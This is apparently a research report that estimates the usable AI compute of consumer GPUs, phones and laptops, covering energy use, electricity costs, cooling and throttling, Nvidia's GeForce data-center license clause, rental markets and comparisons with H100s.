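A million RTX 5090s at full load would draw 575 MW for the cards alone. About 212,000 H100s have the same combined BF16 peak and draw 148 MW, while 93,000 B200s draw 93 MW. To match the RTX 5090s' FP4 peak, H100s running in FP8 would draw 593 MW, slightly more than the RTX 5090s, while B200s would draw 186 MW.

Over a year, the million cards would use 5 terawatt-hours (TWh), about 1 percent of the 485 TWh that Patel and Singh cite for all data centers in 2025. The world could supply that much. Homes already have grid connections, while a new 148 MW data center may have to wait years for one. But the cards would use nearly four times as much electricity as the data center for the same BF16 peak.

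The penalty was somewhat smaller in an actual training run. The RTX 5090s used at most 12.9 megawatt-hours (MWh) to train Puro-2B, while H100s would have needed 4.7 MWh in BF16. At nine cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the additional 8.2 MWh costs about $740, much less than the roughly $15,000 the team saved compared with renting H100s.

### Energy per token

Measurements of energy per token show how much the workload matters. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) trained LoRA adapters on an iPhone 17 Pro and calculated the energy from the drop in battery charge. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured text generation for one user on phones and a laptop. The table also includes estimates for desktop cards. Most of these estimates are upper limits because they assume that the card draws its full rated power.

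| Device and task | Tokens per second | Power (W) | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro, LoRA, 3 billion weights | about 100 | 4.1, measured | 0.04 |
| RTX 4090, full training, 3 billion, BF16 | 7,000 | 450, rated | 0.06 |
| RTX 4060, LoRA, 1.5 billion | 360 to 628 | 95 to 115, assumed | 0.15 to 0.32 |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra, one user, 1.5 billion | 10.8 | 1.6, measured | 0.15 |
| Laptop RTX 4050, one user, 1.5 billion | 132 | 34, measured | 0.26 |
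| RTX 5090, one user, 4 billion | 171 | 575, rated | 3.4 |
| RTX 5090, 128 users, 8 billion | 6,894 | 575, rated | 0.08 |

The phone and the RTX 4090 both perform about 0.3 trillion useful operations per joule in training. This estimate counts roughly four operations per weight for each token for LoRA, which computes no gradients for the frozen weights, and six for full training. The phone is slow because it can get rid of only four watts of heat.

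Avinash's figures for the RTX 4060 are much worse than the phone's, although the model is half the size. Even the lowest is almost four times as high, probably because the runs were very slow for that card.

Generating text for one user takes far more energy per operation than training. The laptop's GPU performed about 12 billion operations per joule, one-thirtieth of the RTX 5090's BF16 rating, because most of the energy goes into reading weights and keeping the chip running. Serving 128 users at once cuts the RTX 5090's energy per token about fortyfold, even with a model twice the size. The card's single-user energy figure is probably too high, because a card waiting for memory seldom draws full power.

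### What the owner pays

An RTX 5090 running continuously at its rated power uses 5,037 kWh a year, about half the electricity an average US household uses. US households pay roughly 18 cents per kWh and households in the European Union about 29 euro cents. Large US industrial customers pay about nine cents, which is a fair guide to what data centers pay.

| Customer | Price per kWh | One RTX 5090, per year | H100s with the same BF16 peak, per year |
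|---|---|---|---|
| US household | $0.18 | $907 | $234 |
| EU household | €0.29 | €1,461 | €377 |
| US data center | $0.09 | $453 | $117 |

A US household would pay almost eight times as much for electricity to run consumer chips as a data center would to run H100s with the same total peak FLOP/s. The household's electricity price is twice as high, and its chips draw almost four times as much power. The other parts of the computer would add about a quarter to the household's bill.

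Electricity is a smaller share of the total cost for a data center than for a gamer lending out a graphics card. An H100 uses about six cents of electricity an hour at industrial prices and rents for $3.25 an hour. The gamer has already paid for the card, so electricity is most of the cost of lending it out.

Renting out the card can cover the cost of electricity in the United States. The RTX 4090 server that Luo, Gao and colleagues tested cost 29 cents an hour per card. Suppose an owner could charge the same and kept 22 cents after a marketplace's commission. A home computer with an RTX 4090 draws about 600 W, and the electricity costs 11 cents an hour in the United States and 17 euro cents (roughly 20 US cents) in Europe. After paying for electricity, an American owner would earn 11 cents an hour, or about $480 a year if customers rented the card half the time, while a European owner would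 earn about 2 cents an hour.

These estimates are optimistic, because a home computer has far less main memory than that server and would rent for less. They also leave out wear and the power the computer uses when no one is renting it.

### Circuits, rooms and racks

An ordinary US household circuit carries 15 amps at 120 volts, or 1,800 W. The electrical code limits loads that run for three hours or more to 80 percent of that, or 1,440 W. Two RTX 5090s draw 1,150 W and the rest of the computer adds about 200 W, so a two-card machine stays just under the limit if nothing else on the circuit is running. A third card would exceed it. European circuits run at 230 volts and can usually carry about twice as much power.

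Four Max-Q cards would draw about as much power as two RTX 5090s but have four times the two 5090s' combined BF16 peak. An eight-card server like those that trained Puro-2B needs 4,600 W for its cards alone, which is more than three US household circuits can supply continuously.

A computer drawing 725 W warms a room about as much as a space heater on half power. The heat is useful in winter, when it replaces some other heating, but in summer it can make continuous use impractical in a small room. The fans also have to run all night, and the noise may bother an owner who sleeps in the same room more than the electricity bill does.

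Moving the cards into a data center solves these problems but creates a new cooling problem. Most gaming cards have open coolers, which draw air from a roomy case and blow much of it back into it. In a tightly packed server, each card would take in hot exhaust from its neighbor. Server cards are instead cooled by airflow from the chassis and the building. According to NVIDIA, the PCIe version of the H100 has no fan and relies on the server to push air through its heatsink.

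SabrePC's *NVIDIA RTX PRO Blackwell 96GB of VRAM per GPU* lists three versions of the RTX PRO 6000 for different settings: a fanless server card, a 600 W workstation card with air flowing through it, and the 300 W Max-Q card with its own fan. NVIDIA recommends the Max-Q card for workstations with up to four GPUs. Eight gaming cards can run in one server, as Puro-2B's did, but the builder has to provide more space or different cooling.

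### Laptops

Two laptops with the same GPU model can differ greatly in speed. Nvidia lets manufacturers set the power of the laptop RTX 4060 anywhere from 35 to 115 W, with boost clocks from 1,470 to 2,370 MHz. The GPU's BF16 peak is about 29 TFLOP/s at the highest boost clock but only 18 TFLOP/s at the lowest, so a thin laptop may have just 62 percent of the top rating. Counting every such laptop at the top rating therefore overstates their total compute, even if none of them slows down from heat.

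Unplugging the laptop lowers the GPU's power limit further. In the test by Tummalapalli and colleagues, the laptop's RTX 4050 could draw up to 75 W on mains power but only about 34 W on battery. The lower limit would slow training more than text generation, where it probably had little effect because 132 tokens per second is already about three-quarters of what the card's memory bandwidth allows.

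The battery charge fell by 12 percent during 20 answers, which took less than six minutes in total. At that rate a full charge would last about 45 minutes, whereas the paper estimates two to three hours.

### Phones

Phones have no fans, so they lose heat only through their glass and metal cases. Tummalapalli and colleagues had an iPhone 16 Pro generate the same 819-token answer 20 times, with a one-second pause between runs. Its speed peaked at 40.5 tokens per second, averaged 25.0 from the third answer to the sixteenth, and settled at 23.7, which is 41.5 percent below the peak. Most of the slowdown came within the first two minutes.

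The Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed less. It peaked at 12.2 tokens per second and averaged 10.4 from the eighth answer on, a drop of 15 percent, though the last answer was 22 percent below the peak. The test conditions favored the phone, because the display was off and the software processed prompts in small pieces to avoid heating the chip. The phone throttled more in earlier runs without these measures.

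A device can generate more text before it overheats if it runs more slowly from the start. *EnerInfer* (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion weights until the device's shell reached its temperature limit. The model generated 690 tokens in 40 seconds at the default clock settings and 1,784 tokens in 165 seconds at lower clock rates. The device started at 37 °C, so a cool one would have lasted longer in both cases.

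Training heats a phone for hours. On the iPhone 17 Pro, Geyko and colleagues measured 166 tokens per second at the start and 83 to 89 after the phone had warmed up. Half of the slowdown occurred within six minutes. The lower speed corresponds to about 1 TFLOP/s of useful work on one of the best phones available. The worldwide total for phones assumes 5 TFLOP/s for every phone.

Pausing training to let the phone cool does not increase the total work it does per hour. The phone recovered 95 percent of its lost speed within six minutes of stopping training, so Geyko and colleagues tried several schedules of pauses. A one-second pause after each training step reduced the total work per hour by 8 to 9 percent, and a three-second pause reduced it by 21 to 22 percent. Ten minutes of training followed by two minutes of rest reduced it by 11 to 12 percent. The phone was already running at the power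 its case could dissipate, and faster bursts use more energy per operation.

According to *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), throttling can increase the total energy of a task because the task takes longer. This is possible if the display and other parts stay on, but the measurements suggest that throttling reduces the energy used by the chip itself. The Galaxy's last answer was its slowest and used the least energy per token, 0.128 joules against an average of 0.146.

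A full charge of the iPhone was enough to train on about 1.3 million tokens. Plugging it in removed that limit but made training 5 to 10 percent slower, probably because charging also produces heat. iOS cut off the GPU within seconds when the training app left the foreground, so the display had to stay on and the owner could not use the phone for anything else during training.

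## The data-center clause in Nvidia's driver license

A company could avoid several of the losses described so far by buying gaming cards in bulk and running them in one building with cheap power, strong cooling and fast links. But Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards need a driver, the software that the operating system and AI programs use to control the card, and the license for that driver prohibits its use in data centers.

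### The current terms

The current license dates from February 25, 2025. In clause 2.8, Nvidia limits GeForce software to GeForce or Titan cards "you own" and adds that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". (Titan was an expensive line of cards also sold to individuals.) Clause 2.7 forbids users from renting out the software or using it to "provide commercial hosting services" unless another part of the license expressly allows it, and no other part does. Clause 1.1 permits deployment on infrastructure that the user owns or leases, but only for the user's own purposes.

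The table gives a plain reading of these clauses for the ways in which people use GeForce cards for AI.

| Use of a GeForce card | Position under the license |
|---|---|
| The owner runs AI software at home | Allowed |
| The owner donates computing time to a project such as Folding@home | Probably allowed |
| The owner runs other people's AI jobs at home for money | Unclear |
| The owner lets paying customers log in to a computer at home | Probably breaches clause 2.7 |
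| A company runs its own cards in a data center | Breaches clause 2.8 |
| A company rents out servers with GeForce cards | Breaches clause 2.7, and clause 2.8 if they are in a data center |

Customers of a rental service may also be in breach if they install the driver on a rented server, because they are using it on a card they do not own. The American gamer who might earn $480 a year by renting out an RTX 4090 would probably have to break the license to do so.

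Clause 2.8 names only GeForce and Titan, so companies may put professional cards such as the RTX PRO 6000 in data centers. Nvidia (2018) wrote a separate license for its data-center driver that covers cloud customers who receive the driver as part of a virtual machine.

The February 2025 version was still on Nvidia's website in June 2026. *Terms and Conditions*, a page of the company's technical documentation, also contained both clauses in April 2026. Nvidia updated its general software license in May 2026, but that license covers its business AI software, virtual GPUs, confidential computing and networking products, not GeForce drivers (Nvidia, 2026).

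An older GeForce license was also still online in July 2026 on one of Nvidia's regional pages. It allows "blockchain processing" (in practice, mostly cryptocurrency mining) in data centers, but already bans commercial hosting and requires users to own their cards. Nvidia had dropped the blockchain exception by February 2023, the date of the license that the Linux distribution Debian includes with its driver package.

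### How the restriction arrived

Nvidia added the data-center clause on November 30, 2017, according to a notice from Sakura Internet, a Japanese hosting company. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) dates the change about a month later, because a December 31 copy of the license in Google's cache lacked the clause. Sakura's date is more likely, because a user quoted the clause from Nvidia's website on December 25 in *Wrong license information for NVidia proprietary driver* (2017), an Ubuntu bug report on Launchpad.

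That user had a server with a GeForce GTX 1080 at the hosting company Hetzner and wanted to know whether to shut it down. The license file in Ubuntu's driver package did not contain the clause, but Nvidia's website showed the new terms even for an older version of the driver. The user asked whether Nvidia had changed the license retroactively.

The clause made a large difference to costs. Morris (2018) reported that a high-end GeForce card cost more than $700, while the Tesla V100, Nvidia's data-center card at the time, cost nearly $10,000. The V100 was much faster, but a technician at a medical research facility told The Register that gaming cards were good enough for much of the facility's data processing.

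Until then, a technical limit had helped keep the two markets apart. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* explains that Nvidia restricted its gaming cards in double precision, a 64-bit format that matters for many scientific simulations but not for games. The GTX 1080 Ti reached 0.355 TFLOP/s in that format and the V100 about 7, according to The Register. Newer workloads, most obviously AI, needed 64-bit precision less, so customers began to fill data centers with the cheaper gaming cards.

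Nvidia gave a different reason, telling The Register that GeForce and Titan cards "were never designed for data center deployments", where cards run around the clock in crowded racks, and that it wanted to discourage misuse. Its Tesla cards came with a three-year warranty for data-center work, technical support and a guaranteed supply. After customers complained on Reddit, Nvidia made the same argument to CNBC, as Data Center Dynamics reported, and said it did not intend to prohibit research uses below data-center scale.

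The point about heat has some merit, because the open coolers on most gaming cards work badly in a packed server, but that justifies refusing warranty claims rather than forbidding data-center use. The technician who spoke to The Register thought most institutions would accept losing the warranty, but objected that the clause exposed researchers to legal threats.

The blockchain exception is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's explanation. Cryptocurrency miners also ran cards at full load day and night, often in crowded halls, but Nvidia allowed them to continue. Data Center Dynamics wrote that many people saw the clause as a way to protect sales of Tesla cards. A commenter quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA EULA Update Forbids GeForce GPUs In Data Centers* argued that miners could buy from Nvidia's competitors, but that Nvidia had a monopoly in machine learning and could charge more there. Unlike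 concern about heat and reliability, this account explains the exception as well as the ban.

### What counts as a data center

The license does not define "datacenter". When The Register asked, Nvidia acknowledged that there are many types and described them as typically "larger-scale deployments, often in multi-server racks", that give many users access to always-on GPUs. It contrasted them with PCs and small networks used for company and academic research. This description is not part of the license, and Nvidia gave it before anyone was training language models on dozens of gaming cards.

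Lambda, which sells GPU servers, discussed with its lawyers what counts as a data center. Its post *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* concludes that nobody could reasonably call a small rack in an office server room a data center, but that a warehouse full of servers would almost certainly be one. The post says it is not legal advice.

Many AI clusters fall between these two cases. The twelve servers that trained Puro-2B, for example, resemble a small data center, but one university research group used them and gave the results away. Nvidia's assurance to researchers does not settle whether the clause applies to such a cluster, because it covers only work that does "not operate at data center scale". Courts often interpret unclear terms in a standard contract against the company that wrote them, but this would help a small office more than a cluster of this size.

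### Enforcement

The license covers the driver, not the card, and Nvidia's older text explicitly excludes hardware sales. A company can therefore buy a thousand RTX 5090s and mount them in data-center racks without breaching the license until it installs the driver. This distinction makes little practical difference, because the cards can do hardly any AI work without Nvidia's software.

According to Lambda's post, users could avoid the clause by continuing to use a driver released before the change. This does not work for current hardware such as the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, which came out years later and need newer drivers.

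Under clause 7, a breach ends the license automatically and without notice, and the user must then destroy every copy of the software. Anyone who keeps copying and using it may be infringing Nvidia's copyright. Nvidia took this position against Sakura Internet, which rented out servers with four Titan X cards, according to Sakura's notice of December 21, 2017, which TechPowerUp published in a machine translation. Nvidia wrote to Sakura that downloading the GeForce driver onto these servers infringed its copyright, and apparently asked Sakura to stop providing the servers to customers who had downloaded the driver on or after December 7. Sakura stopped taking new orders while it consulted experts, but continued to offer servers with Tesla cards.

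Sakura's appears to be the only publicly known case of enforcement. Nvidia told The Register that when it learns of an unlicensed use, it tries to understand the user's reasons and find another way to meet their needs. It asked anyone in doubt to contact its sales department, so a business would probably have been offered more expensive cards. The current license also requires users to give Nvidia information on request so it can check their compliance.

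No court seems to have ruled on the clause. That is weak evidence that Nvidia tolerates breaches, because a dispute could easily go unnoticed. The 2023 license sent disputes to California courts, but the 2025 version sends most of them to arbitration, which is usually private. Nvidia can still ask a court for an order to protect its intellectual property.

A hosting company also cannot rely on Nvidia's past inaction, because clause 19 lets Nvidia enforce any term later, however long it has waited. For large cloud companies, the text of the license may matter less than their relationship with Nvidia. They need its data-center chips, which have often been scarce, and openly breaking the license to use gaming cards would put that relationship at risk.

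### Open-source drivers and other manufacturers

Part of Nvidia's Linux driver is open source. According to Debian's license file, most source files of the kernel modules, which run in the core of the operating system, are under the MIT license, but the "blobs", the parts that Nvidia supplies only as binary code, are not. The MIT license allows any use, including in data centers.

The clause still applies to a data center that uses the open-source modules, because AI programs for Nvidia cards also depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on GPUs, and CUDA's driver library comes only in binary form. A company could in principle write a replacement, but the common programs for training and inference are written for CUDA.

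The Puro-2B team could enable peer-to-peer transfer between cards by changing the driver's open-source modules, but letting a card exchange data directly with the network adapter required a small change to CUDA's binary driver. The license forbids modifying binary software (clause 2.3) and bypassing technical limits in it (clause 2.6). Luo and colleagues write that the license prevents them from disclosing the details. Other teams can still follow the published recipe with the standard driver, at the lower network speed it allows.

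AMD and Intel do not impose a comparable restriction on their drivers for Linux, the operating system of most AI servers. AMD publishes its Linux graphics driver and most of its AI software under open-source licenses, and Intel does the same with its Linux software for computing on GPUs. By the usual definition, an open-source license cannot forbid use in a particular field. TechPowerUp suggested in 2017 that data centers could switch to AMD entirely, but Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that AMD's AI software had been less successful than Nvidia's.

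Apple also restricts the use of its hardware through a software license. The macOS license lets owners lease out Macs only for software development and related testing, and each lease must last at least 24 hours. A company may run AI models on a roomful of Macs for its own purposes, but renting them out for general AI work would be hard to fit within those terms.

### Rentals and servers in 2025 and 2026

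Luo and colleagues attribute the lack of a widely available public rental channel for the RTX 5090 to Nvidia's license. An eight-card server cost them about $1,763 a month, or an estimated $0.31 an hour per card. Some private providers confirmed that they charge similar rates, so they evidently rent out the cards despite the license but don't advertise them to the public.

Other companies do advertise GeForce servers. *GPU VPS ホスティング*, a Japanese page from the small cloud company Cloudzy, lists servers with RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s as well as A100s and RTX PRO 6000s. Prices start at $506 a month, or about 69 cents an hour. Each customer gets a whole card, with CUDA already installed. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai and RunPod have also rented out GeForce cards for years, many of them supplied by small owners.

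The claim that no rental channel exists is therefore too broad, although it may be accurate for the platforms the team looked at. It is more accurate for large deployments. The biggest cloud companies rent out data-center GPUs, so a customer who wants hundreds of RTX 5090s on one fast network has few providers to choose from.

In September 2026, several reports described businesses buying up RTX 5090s. *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000* (Amir, 2026) reported that AI server builders were supposedly buying the card by the pallet, but warned that the photographs behind the story might be AI-generated. *Can Nvidia's GeForce gaming GPU really be repurposed for AI computing?* (Patrizio, 2026) traced the story to HKEPC, a Hong Kong news outlet, and found prices above $5,000 in some markets, up from $1,999 at launch.

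These reports are poor evidence that companies are ignoring the license. According to Patrizio, HKEPC described RTX 5090s replacing professional cards in workstations, and a workstation in an office is not a data center. The high prices suggest strong demand, but the memory shortage has also raised the price of graphics cards. Nvidia did not answer Patrizio's request for comment.

### The effect on usable compute

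The clause directly limits the compute available from cards in homes by banning commercial hosting, which makes it risky for a law-abiding company to build a business on renting those cards. It does not slow down any card or stop people from running AI at home. Most existing gaming cards would not move to data centers if Nvidia dropped the clause, because their owners bought them to play games.

The clause has a larger effect on new cards. A company that obeys the license cannot put RTX 5090s in a data center, where they would run all day with enough cooling and a fast network. But it can still use the same chip design there by buying Nvidia's professional cards, which do not have the limit on FP32 accumulation. For these buyers, the clause mainly raises the price of compute.

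Luo and colleagues put the RTX PRO 6000 at $1.89 an hour and the RTX 5090 at $0.31, so at peak speed the RTX 5090 performs 2.5 times as many BF16 operations per dollar. The true difference is probably smaller, because the $1.89 is a rental rate and the $0.31 is only an estimate of cost.

Purchase prices lead to a different conclusion for 2026. The table uses the prices that Patrizio and Amir report and the peak dense throughput of both cards.

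| Card and price | Per BF16 TFLOP/s | Per FP4 TFLOP/s | Per GB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at launch, $1,999 | $9.50 | $1.20 | $62 |
| RTX 5090, September 2026, $5,000 | $24 | $3.00 | $156 |
| RTX 5090, highest reported, $9,000 | $43 | $5.40 | $281 |
| RTX PRO 6000, $12,000 to $15,000 | $24 to $30 | $6.00 to $7.40 | $125 to $156 |

For BF16 training, the RTX 5090 is hardly the bargain Patrizio calls it at $5,000, because the RTX PRO 6000 costs about the same per TFLOP/s and no more per gigabyte of memory. Matching one RTX PRO 6000 in BF16 also takes 2.4 RTX 5090s, which draw about 1,380 W instead of 600 W. If the RTX 5090 costs $9,000, it is clearly the worse buy for this work, regardless of the license.

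For inference in FP4, the RTX 5090 remains cheaper per unit of peak speed at every price in the table, as long as the model fits in 32 GB. The analyst Jon Peddie drew a similar distinction, telling Patrizio that the card was a cheap choice for in-house systems that run small models and don't need error correction, but not for the largest cloud companies, which have to handle every kind of workload. Many of those companies would presumably avoid gaming cards even if the license allowed them.

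The price of professional cards may also be rising. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* reports a list price of $17,999 in November 2026 for a card with 84 GB of memory and as many active cores as the RTX 5090. TechRadar attributes the $16,000 difference from the RTX 5090's launch price to the additional memory. Buyers may also put the card in a data center, and the list price does not show how much of the difference is for that permission.

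## How the losses combine for one card and for many devices

Several of the losses described so far overlap, and data-center chips share some of them, so multiplying a gaming card's peak by every loss would make the card look much worse than it is. A fair comparison therefore starts with the fraction of peak FLOP/s that data-center chips achieve.

### How much data-center chips deliver

In 2023, Epoch AI gave a range of 20 to 70 percent of peak for training runs, and recent large runs are mostly in the lower half of that range. Swiss researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus on Nvidia chips with the same peak as the H100. According to *Apertus* (2025), the main run took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about six million GPU-hours, which is 312 TFLOP/s per chip, or 32 percent of peak. This figure excludes failures and downtime. With overheads included, the team thinks such a run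 would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which lowers the average to 21 percent.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Reflection trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, at 21 percent of BF16 peak. Productive training took up only 77 percent of the 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs, so the average over the whole run was about 16 percent of peak. Fixes later raised the productive share to 92 percent. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21 percent of peak on up to 512 A100s, and 8 percent in a later phase of training.

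Nvidia's own training software does better. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 TFLOP/s per H100 for DeepSeek-V3, which is 37 percent of the BF16 peak but only 19 percent of the peak for FP8, the format that run used. Nvidia's engineers did a lot of work to reach that speed, cutting communication from up to 60 percent of training time to less than 10 percent.

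Typical results are lower than these showcase runs suggest. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that training on a group of Nvidia's internal clusters averaged about 20 percent MFU over two weeks, against the 35 to 50 percent they consider healthy. Only a fifth of the workloads had reported MFU figures, and some of those were wrong. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software miscounted the operations in an unusual model design and reported 54 percent, while the chips' own counters showed 26 percent.

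Gaming cards do better than this when the model fits. The first phase of Puro-2B ran at 73 percent, and single RTX 4090s running LLMQ in BF16 reached 71 to 81 percent on models of up to seven billion parameters. These percentages are inflated because Nvidia's limit on FP32 accumulation halves the peak speed used to calculate them. Measured against the peak without that limit, 71 percent would be 36 percent. The models were also small, which makes them easier to train efficiently than a 500-billion-parameter model spread over thousands of chips.

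An H100 training small models is a closer comparison for a gaming card. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s, reports 9.06 × 10²¹ operations in 5,682 GPU-hours, or 45 percent of peak. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reached only 12 percent. Gaming cards therefore do not have lower MFU than data-center chips, at least for models that fit in their memory.

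Inference uses less of the peak in data centers as well. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured an audio model called Bagpiper on one H100. Without batching, the model generated 52.7 tokens per second at 0.096 percent MFU. With batching and better software, it generated 5,694.5 tokens per second at 9.95 percent MFU. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), which simulates inference services, assumes higher utilization, with 45 percent for an H100 during prefill and 30 percent during decode. For the L40S, which shares its chip design with the RTX 4090, it assumes 32 percent during prefill and 8 percent during decode. These assumed values are planning constants taken from published benchmarks.

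The figures are low partly because chat services have to answer users quickly. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) reports that these services usually aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token. This target limits how many requests they can batch. The paper estimates that at 100 milliseconds per token, the arithmetic units are idle for more than 90 percent of each decode step.

Chips in shared clusters are often idle. *DeepShare* (2026) cites production studies with overall GPU utilization of 25 to 52 percent, and its own one-week study of a university cluster with 219 GPUs found an average of 19.8 percent. Researchers submitted most jobs during working hours, and each group had a fixed quota, so jobs waited in line while other groups' GPUs were idle. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half of all jobs in another research cluster used less than 5 percent of the processor on average,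 even though each job had exclusive use of its GPUs.

These figures measure how busy a GPU is. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a GPU can stay busy while its MFU drops, so the share of peak FLOP/s that such clusters deliver is probably lower than these figures.

### Which losses multiply and which overlap

For a job that a card can run, the operations that a group of cards delivers in a day are

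cards × share enrolled × seconds available × peak FLOP/s × MFU

These factors multiply because each applies only to what the others leave. MFU, for instance, covers only the time when the job is running.

Memory bandwidth does not belong in the formula, because MFU already includes its effect. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives the exact relation:

MFU = share of bandwidth used × arithmetic intensity ÷ machine balance

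One example is the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, which must perform 74 operations per byte read from memory to reach its peak FLOP/s. Generating text in batches of 64 performs only about 11. If the software uses 80 percent of the memory bandwidth, model FLOP utilization (MFU) is 12 percent. Reducing that figure again for slow memory would count the same loss twice.

A low MFU can also include the loss from a lack of memory, which limits the batch size. *PipeMax* (2026) calculates that 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens need about 133 GB of key-value cache with Qwen3-32B, more than an H100 has. The MFU likewise already includes losses from offloading, slow links between cards in one machine, and throttling if the speed was measured under those conditions.

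The peak in the formula also has to be the one for the precision at which the MFU was measured, not the advertised figure.

If a model does not fit on a card, the card's usable compute for that job is zero, however fast the card is. An estimate should therefore leave such cards out of the count rather than give them a lower speed. For example, if only one computer in twenty has enough main memory for a training job, the estimate should count only those computers, without reducing their speed for memory.

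Offloading relaxes this rule for inference, but often too little to matter. *Silicon Showdown* (2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090. Compressed to two or three bits per weight, the model fit on the card and generated 76 tokens per second. At four bits, about a quarter of it had to be kept in main memory, and the speed fell to between two and four tokens per second.

Nvidia's license and the price of electricity affect how many owners take part and for how long, not how fast each card runs. An enrollment rate taken from real projects therefore already reflects the effect of electricity costs. A separate discount for the license makes sense only if that rate comes from unpaid projects, which the license probably allows, and the estimate is for a paid service.

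Multiplying averages also assumes that the quantities being averaged are unrelated. Suppose one card runs at 100 TFLOP/s and is available for 20 hours, and another runs at 20 TFLOP/s for 4 hours. Multiplying their average speed by their average hours gives 720 TFLOP/s-hours per card, or 1,440 for the pair, but together they deliver 2,080. Anderson found that volunteers' computers were mostly modern and high-end, so an estimate based on the average owner's card may be somewhat too low.

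### One RTX 5090 beside one H100

At its advertised speed, an RTX 5090 would perform 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a day. The table shows what it might deliver in the four reference workloads, based on these assumptions:

- The RTX 5090 is in a home computer that is on for five hours, two of which its owner spends playing games, so it works for three hours.
- The H100 works for 77 percent of the day, the productive share in Beam's training run.
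- Both run at speeds measured on real workloads, though not on the same models.

| Workload | RTX 5090 while running (TFLOP/s) | RTX 5090, operations per day | Share of advertised | H100 while running (TFLOP/s) | H100, operations per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text for one user | 1.4 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.005% | 0.95 | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Text for many users | 113 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.4% | 98 | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ |
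| Training a model that fits | 238 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.9% | 443 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training a model too large for one card | 0 | 0 | 0% | 312 | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |

The RTX 5090's speeds come from Qwen3-4B for one user, Qwen3-8B in FP4 with 128 requests, and the first phase of Puro-2B. The H100's speeds come from Bagpiper (without and with batching), Neurograf, and Apertus.

The H100 looks slow in the first row because Bagpiper ran in plain PyTorch. An H100 would deliver about 2.5 TFLOP/s for one user at three-quarters of its bandwidth limit, the share that good software reaches on the RTX 5090. One person's chats would need far less than three hours of continuous writing from the gaming card, though a coding agent might use that much.

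In the second row, the RTX 5090 benefits from its FP4 units, which the H100 lacks. The H100 might also do much better with another model. *Simulate Before You Scale* assumes 30 percent utilization for decode, at which the H100 would reach about 300 TFLOP/s.

Training a small model is the gaming card's best case, but the H100 still delivers eleven times as much compute per day. The H100 is only 1.9 times as fast, but it runs 6.2 times as many hours. If both cards ran the same hours, the RTX 5090 would deliver 54 percent as much as the H100, although its BF16 peak is 21 percent as high. Part of this difference comes from FP8, because Puro-2B's mixture of FP8 and BF16 ran 1.36 times as fast as BF16 alone. With BF16 alone, the RTX 5090 would deliver about 40 percent as much as the H100 over the same hours.

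The zero in the last row applies to a single card. One H100 could not train a 70-billion-parameter model either, but H100s are normally installed in clusters built for that purpose. An RTX 5090 in a home has only an ordinary internet connection to the other cards it would need.

### Ten million RTX 4090s

Ten million RTX 4090-class cards have a combined BF16 peak of 1.65 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to that of 1.67 million H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to You's estimate, so the two have about the same nominal compute.

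The table estimates how much compute an outside organization could get from those cards if it wanted to train models small enough for each card to hold a complete copy.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective utilization, share of BF16 peak | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Share of the day available | 12.5% | 25% | 60% |
| Share of owners enrolled | 0.035% | 1% | 10% |
| Compute delivered, as H100s at full peak | 7 | 1,670 | 70,000 |
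| H100s needed to do the same work | 21 | 4,800 | 200,000 |

The high estimate of utilization assumes that each card trains its own model at 70 percent MFU, slightly below what single RTX 4090s have reached. In the middle estimate, cards train with DiLoCo in groups of eight over home connections, which leaves 57 percent of their compute. The low estimate replaces the eight-node loss with the sixfold loss that Epoch AI extrapolated for 10,000 nodes. This is pessimistic, because the low case enrolls only 3,500 cards.

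For the hours a computer is free each day, the low value is three and the middle value is six, which is a guess. The high value is Anderson's 60 percent for volunteers' desktop computers.

**Enrollment.** The low value is the share of PCs in BOINC projects in 2018, and the high value is the top of Anderson's range for people who learn about volunteer computing. The middle value of 1 percent is a guess that payment would attract about 20 times the share that Folding@home had at its peak.

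The last row assumes that H100s training small models reach Neurograf's 45 percent MFU for 77 percent of the day, so they deliver about 35 percent of their peak.

In the middle case, ten million gaming cards do as much work as 4,800 H100s, which is 0.3 percent of the number implied by the cards' combined peak FLOP/s. The next table starts from that case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | H100s, low value | H100s, high value | High ÷ low |
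|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 1,200 | 8,300 | 7 |
| Hours | 2,400 | 11,500 | 4.8 |
| Enrollment | 170 | 48,000 | 286 |

Enrollment matters far more than the other two combined. It also has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has run a large paid network of home gaming cards for AI long enough to show how many owners would join. If every owner enrolled, the middle case would provide the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, and the remaining discount would be a factor of only 3.5.

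The result also depends on how much of their peak the H100s in the comparison deliver. If they were in a badly managed research cluster and delivered 5 percent, the cards in the middle case would equal 33,000 of them.

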